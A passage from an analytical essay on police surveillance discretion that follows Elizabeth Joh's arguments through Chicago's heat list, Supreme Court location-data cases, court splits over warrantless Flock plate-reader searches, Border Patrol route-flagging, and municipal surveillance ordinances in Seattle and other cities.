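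Krishnamurthy and Brayne agree that decisions move away from the street but disagree about whether anyone examines them afterwards. In Chicago, Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders were supposed to answer for their use of the heat list. In 33 of them nobody mentioned the list, and in six somebody mentioned it and moved on. In the other nine, senior officers gave some guidance, such as finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, but the researchers saw no sign that anyone followed up. These findings give little support to Krishnamurthy's hope that someone will examine the decisions.

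Choices made in software are "less visible" to the public, but someone with the authority to demand the records can examine them far better than an officer's memory. The Chicago Office of Inspector General was able to establish which facts went into the scores, when the department had last updated them and which agencies had received them. No inspector could do that for thousands of hunches on patrol. The office published its findings nearly three months after the program had ended, however.

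### Joh's later articles

Joh later revised her account of who holds the discretion. Her 2016 article had treated secretive vendors as an obstacle to oversight. In *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing*, Joh (2017) argued that vendors also shape what the police do. When one company dominates a market, a department has to accept that company's design choices, and the constitutional limits on the police do not apply to the company.

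Joh's first example is the device that imitates a cell tower. A 2011 agreement required Baltimore's police to seek dismissal of a case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about the device. In St. Louis, prosecutors dropped robbery charges the day before defense lawyers were due to question an officer about it, though the prosecutors denied any connection. Joh blames the manufacturer, the Harris Corporation, for most of the secrecy, but her evidence points to the government as well. Harris asked for confidentiality, but federal regulators made police departments coordinate with the FBI, and the Baltimore agreement gave the FBI the power to approve disclosures. Tucson's agreement gave that power to Harris.

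In *Feeding the Machine*, Joh (2017) argued that the police produce big data as well as use it, though people tend to treat them only as customers, much like users of Netflix. Police priorities and omissions therefore become the program's inputs. She had made the same point about contact cards in 2016. Brayne's fieldwork, also published in 2017, provided a very clear example, since LASER added a point for every contact.

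By 2025, Joh was much less willing to treat the surveillance question as settled. *Police Technology Experiments* opens with Santa Cruz. *Time* named the city's predictive policing program one of the best inventions of 2011, and in 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban such software. Joh argues that when the police test an unproven algorithm on people, they are experimenting on human subjects. Medical researchers who do that need a hypothesis, a protocol and an outside review. They must also respect the subjects' choices, limit harm and avoid putting the burdens on people who are already badly off. The police had none of these controls, and Joh concludes that some of the tools should never have been used.

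Joh cites her 2016 article three times, for the definition of surveillance discretion, the claim that technology has expanded it, and the point that much of it lies outside the Fourth Amendment. She now wants the police to say before they use a tool what would count as success and when they would stop using it, whereas in 2016 she wanted auditors to ask how well a tool was working.

Joh's first case is Chicago, a good example because the police department itself called its program "experimental research". The evidence is more mixed than she suggests, however. She quotes RAND's conclusion that the pilot did not seem to reduce gun violence, but the same sentence in RAND's evaluation adds that the pilot may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. By Joh's own standard, a higher rate of solving crimes counts as a benefit.

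The comparison with medicine also raises the problem of consent. Patients can refuse to take part in a trial, but the police can hardly ask a man's consent before deciding whether to watch him. Joh concedes that police experiments are not strictly scientific because they lack randomization. A proper experiment in Chicago would have put people on the list at random, leaving some who were at high risk without a visit. If the visits saved lives, some of those people would have died for lack of one. But without random assignment, the city spent seven years on the program and never learned whether the visits saved lives.

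Some of the most serious recent cases fall outside the subject Joh defined in 2016. Vagle's (2026) *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, a parallel account of police reliance on AI, begins with Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom facial recognition software linked to a bank fraud in North Dakota. Police arrested her in July 2025 even though she had proof that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. The suspicion was automated, but it concerned a crime already committed, so the case did not involve surveillance discretion. The same is true of the shooting arrests in Chicago. Joh had a reason to leave out such cases, since a known crime at least gives the police something to investigate, but the harm is easier to document in them than in the cases she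 covered.

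## Courts and cities since 2018

The two Supreme Court decisions that have most changed the law on location data since 2016 also began with crimes already committed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI was investigating armed robberies of phone stores and obtained 127 days of a suspect's cell phone location records without a warrant. Five of the nine justices called this a search. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for them that a phone reports its location without its owner doing anything, so the owner hardly shares the information voluntarily. He also worried that police could use such records to trace the past movements of someone they had never thought of following at the time. The decision limited the third-party doctrine only slightly. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, declined to say whether obtaining fewer would be, and did not restrict ordinary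 tools such as security cameras.

On June 29, 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, by six votes to three. Police in Virginia had no suspect in a credit union robbery, so they got a warrant ordering Google to look for phones that had been nearby within a one-hour period. The majority held that obtaining this kind of location history from a company is a search, even though the users had let Google collect it. Judges are still working out what makes such a warrant valid. In August, a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* when he rejected warrants for the records of every phone near a cell tower. The Court has also not decided whether police conduct a search when they query a license plate database.

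Neither case involved surveillance discretion as Joh defines it. *Chatrie* is closer to the "crime-out" searches that Jane Bambauer had defended, because the police did not pick Okello Chatrie in advance. A detective did choose, without going back to the judge, which of the first 19 users Google should tell him more about. The new protection therefore covers a method that leaves the police fairly little choice of target. But in October 2026, a judge in Oklahoma applied the same reasoning to a case in which an officer had simply picked a car.

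### One California plate

Flock Safety is the best-known American seller of license plate readers. A police department can search images from its own cameras and, in many places, from a much wider network. Officers can also search by description, such as a dark SUV with a damaged rear bumper.

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, was sitting in his car beside a highway when a Mazda SUV drove past. Judge Sara Hill found that he followed it only because it had a California plate, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). He also ran the plate through Flock, entering "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. But Hill wrote that "all Alaniz knew was that the vehicle had a California license plate" (quoted in Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights*,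 2026). An audit like Oakland's, which checked whether officers had filled in the form, might well have found no problem with his search.

The query returned more than 50 sightings of the car over a month, in several states. They showed a short trip from Oklahoma to the California-Arizona border and back toward Missouri. Alaniz then pulled over the driver, Melisa Kyle. Press accounts disagree about the violation. Constantin says Kyle was following another car too closely, while Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling*, says she changed lanes without signaling. Smalley also places the lane change before the query, which is hard to reconcile with Hill's finding. Constantin reports that Alaniz gave Kyle a warning, then said that people who made such quick visits to California were mostly moving drugs. When she would not agree to a search, he detained her to wait for a drug-sniffing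 dog. The search that followed turned up a large quantity of methamphetamine.

On October 1, Hill ruled that the original stop was lawful but that the deputy, Alaniz, had no reasonable suspicion to extend it into a drug investigation. She also ruled that his Flock query was itself a Fourth Amendment search, for which he had neither a warrant nor probable cause (Gougherty, 2026, *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows*). She excluded both the plate records and the drugs. Since the finding about the extended stop would probably have excluded the drugs on its own, an appeals court could uphold most of the result without deciding whether a Flock query is a search.

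The main obstacle for Hill was *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police followed a car using a hidden radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another, but it left room for a different rule if police used "dragnet-type" practices. Hill thought plate reader networks were getting close to that. The cameras record every car, whether or not anyone suspects the driver, and a month of records can include trips to a doctor, a lawyer or a fertility clinic. She did not think that driving in public settled the question, because "cell phones also move in public places", and the Supreme Court protects their records.

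Of all the rulings since 2016, this one counts most heavily against Joh's view that the Fourth Amendment would do little about the choice of whom to watch. Hill ruled that Alaniz needed a warrant to look up a stranger's past after picking her out for a trivial reason. But Hill did not hold that he was wrong to follow the car because of its plate, and he could have followed it all day. Her ruling takes away an easy way of learning about the person he had chosen, but does not restrict whom he can choose.

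It also helps only people who are later prosecuted. If the query had shown a month of commuting, Alaniz would probably have let the Mazda go, and Kyle would never have learned that he had read her travel history.

### Judges on the other side

Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, and nearly every court to consider the question before Hill had found no search, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma. The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional (*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, 2026), while Jacob Sullum, writing in Reason, describes the challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful, which better fits the rulings so far. The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a suit challenging San Jose's cameras under the state constitution.

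In March, before *Chatrie*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that officers who used a plate reader had not conducted a search. In September, after *Chatrie*, Judge Virginia Phillips of California reached the same result in *United States v. Riley*. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the cameras of two cities and obtained four photographs of the defendant's cars from each city. Phillips held that these could not amount to an "all-encompassing record" of where he had been, as the Stanford law professor Orin Kerr reported in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). Flock similarly argues in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that its cameras take still images at fixed places and do not continuously log anyone's movements.

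Phillips and Hill could both have been right, since an officer learns much less from eight photographs from two cities than from fifty from several states. In the robbery case *United States v. Sturdivant*, Judge Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" before concluding in 2025 that the plate records differed enough from Carpenter's phone records. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive in November 2026 and relied on the rule from *Knotts*.

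The kidnapping and robbery cases began with a crime and so fall outside Joh's definition, but the rule they established also applies to surveillance within it. If a query is not a search, the Constitution does not require an officer to have a reason to run one, whether he is looking for a kidnapper or is curious about a California plate.

Kerr expects the courts to move further apart. In a lecture recorded in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he argued that judges have only two coherent options: treat these queries as searches every time, or never treat them as searches on public roads. He thinks most people want a rule in between, but that no such rule works well. If the rule depends on how many cameras a town has, the police will stay just below the limit. If it depends on combining data from different cameras, judges have to decide when putting two facts together,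 which courts used to regard as good police work, becomes a search.

On Kerr's reading, *Chatrie* makes a compromise even harder. Judges had often asked how much the police actually learned, but Kerr said the Court had shifted attention to what a technology can do. "What matters is the capability of long-term surveillance," he said, according to Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges*. If he is right, Phillips should not have counted photographs. But one camera on one road is much like an officer standing there taking notes, and it is awkward to require a warrant for it because the police department owns other cameras.

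Kerr is persuasive about judges, who are supposed to derive a line from a principle, although the seven-day line in *Carpenter* suggests that they can accept an arbitrary one for a while. Legislators can set a limit without deriving it from a principle. New Hampshire, for example, requires police to delete a plate scan within three minutes unless it produces a match. In Oklahoma, a state court suppressed plate reader evidence in 2024. Tom Gann, a state representative, argued in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024) that state law already prohibited the cameras the police were using.

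At least one challenge has got past standing, which Joh had counted among the obstacles. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued Norfolk, Virginia, as ordinary drivers over its Flock cameras. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled on whether the cameras violated their rights, a stage the plaintiffs in *Laird v. Tatum* had not reached. The judge ruled against Schmidt and Arrington because he or she thought that cameras at fixed points did not capture the whole of anyone's movements, and they have appealed.

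### The Border Patrol's version of the virtual fence

Alaniz decided for himself that a travel history was suspicious, but the US Border Patrol uses software to do this. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency was monitoring millions of drivers around the country through a network of plate readers, some hidden in ordinary roadside equipment. An algorithm flagged cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then tip off local police, who would find a traffic violation and pull the driver over without saying why they were interested.

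One of the drivers in the AP's account was Alek Schott, a Houston man who had made an overnight business trip to a town nearer the Mexican border. A sheriff's deputy stopped him near San Antonio for drifting over a line, and officers searched his truck and found nothing. Schott's lawsuit revealed group chats in which Border Patrol agents and local deputies exchanged tips about drivers. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the AP that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that law and internal policy govern their use.

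The Border Patrol's system closely resembles the virtual fence Joh described in 2016, in which software flags cars that repeatedly cross a line around a drug market. The Border Patrol's version covers a much larger area and flags cars by the type of journey, so a single trip can be enough. It also leads to a stop more often than Joh's example requires. Under *Whren*, a traffic violation makes the stop lawful whatever the officer's real motive, and nobody has to mention the algorithm unless somebody sues.

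Hill's ruling would not obviously cover such a program. Her case involved an officer who chose one plate and asked for its history. Here the software reads everyone's records, and nobody chooses a plate until a car has been flagged. That was Joh's reason in 2016 for doubting that the mosaic theory could restrain mass sifting. A court that followed Kerr's reading of *Chatrie* might see it differently, since the program is plainly capable of long-term surveillance. A city council has no power over a federal agency. It can only decide whether to share its cameras' data and whether its officers should act on the tips.

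### Seattle and the cities that followed

Joh had more hope that city councils could regulate their own police, and she took Seattle as a model. In March 2013, its council required departments to get its approval before acquiring surveillance equipment and to submit rules for using it. This followed an uproar over police drones acquired with federal money and over a planned network of cameras along the waterfront.

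The ordinance relied on departments to bring their purchases to the council. In September 2016 the Seattle newspaper *The Stranger* revealed that the police had bought software called Geofeedia, which maps social media posts by location, without asking the council in 2014. Joh had held up Seattle as an example, but its police already had an unapproved tool of the kind she was writing about. The ordinance's wording may have contributed, since "equipment" doesn't clearly cover a software subscription.

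Seattle replaced the law in 2017 with a more demanding one that expressly covers software. Departments must write an impact report on each technology, including those they already own, and take public comment before the council votes. The city auditor and, for police tools, an inspector general later review how the technology is used. This is close to the combination of approval and independent audit that Joh proposed.

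The process has not stopped the police from getting more technology. In 2024 the council let them extend plate readers from 11 vehicles to the whole patrol fleet, and it approved street cameras and a center for watching them live. A year later it added cameras in more neighborhoods. Supporters can fairly answer that the law was meant to make elected officials decide in public, and they did. Residents who objected also had a document to respond to, unlike residents of Bellingham when the police there wanted to buy Beware.

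In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its allies began a national campaign for such laws, arguing that residents and their representatives should decide whether the police get a surveillance tool. Around two dozen local governments have adopted some version, including Oakland, San Francisco and San Diego. New York's weaker 2020 law makes the police publish a policy for each technology but gives the city council no vote. Police officials had fought even that requirement, saying disclosure would teach criminals and terrorists how to avoid detection.

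There is little research on the effects of these laws. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft (2019), examined Seattle's 2017 ordinance and efforts in five other cities. It found that in some cases city employees had not recognized that a technology on their own list relied on algorithms. This is a serious problem for Joh's purposes, because a council can't ask who set the threshold for suspicion if the department doesn't know that the tool has one. In New York, the inspector general for the police reported in 2022 that many of the published policies were too general to tell the public much. Neither study compared purchases in cities with and without an ordinance, so they can't show whether these laws lead the police to buy less or use their tools differently.

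The police have also regained some of their discretion. In San Diego they complained that the 2022 ordinance covered so many routine tools that reviewing them would take years and interfere with work with federal agencies, and the council narrowed it in 2024. The complaint had some merit, since a part-time advisory board can't give hundreds of products much attention each. San Francisco's voters went further that March by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before bringing a policy for it to the Board of Supervisors. That reverses the order Joh recommended, and officers will be used to the tool by the time the supervisors see the policy. Oakland kept its review process, but in December 2025 its council approved a new Flock contract that its Privacy Advisory Commission had recommended against.

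Public anger has lately led to the removal of more cameras than any ordinance has. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them, amid protests and numerous reports of officers using the systems to stalk women. Defenders cite studies suggesting that the cameras can reduce car theft. In August 2026 Florida's transportation officials ordered local police to remove plate readers from state highway land within 30 days, citing privacy, misuse and the speed of the expansion, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026). Most of this happened after the cameras were installed, whereas Joh had wanted officials to ask questions before buying them.

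Even a council that asks these questions in time controls only its own police department. In Elk Grove, California, which has about 90 license plate readers, a residents' group says an audit of the records showed that outside agencies, which do not answer to the city council, ran the overwhelming majority of searches of the city's data.
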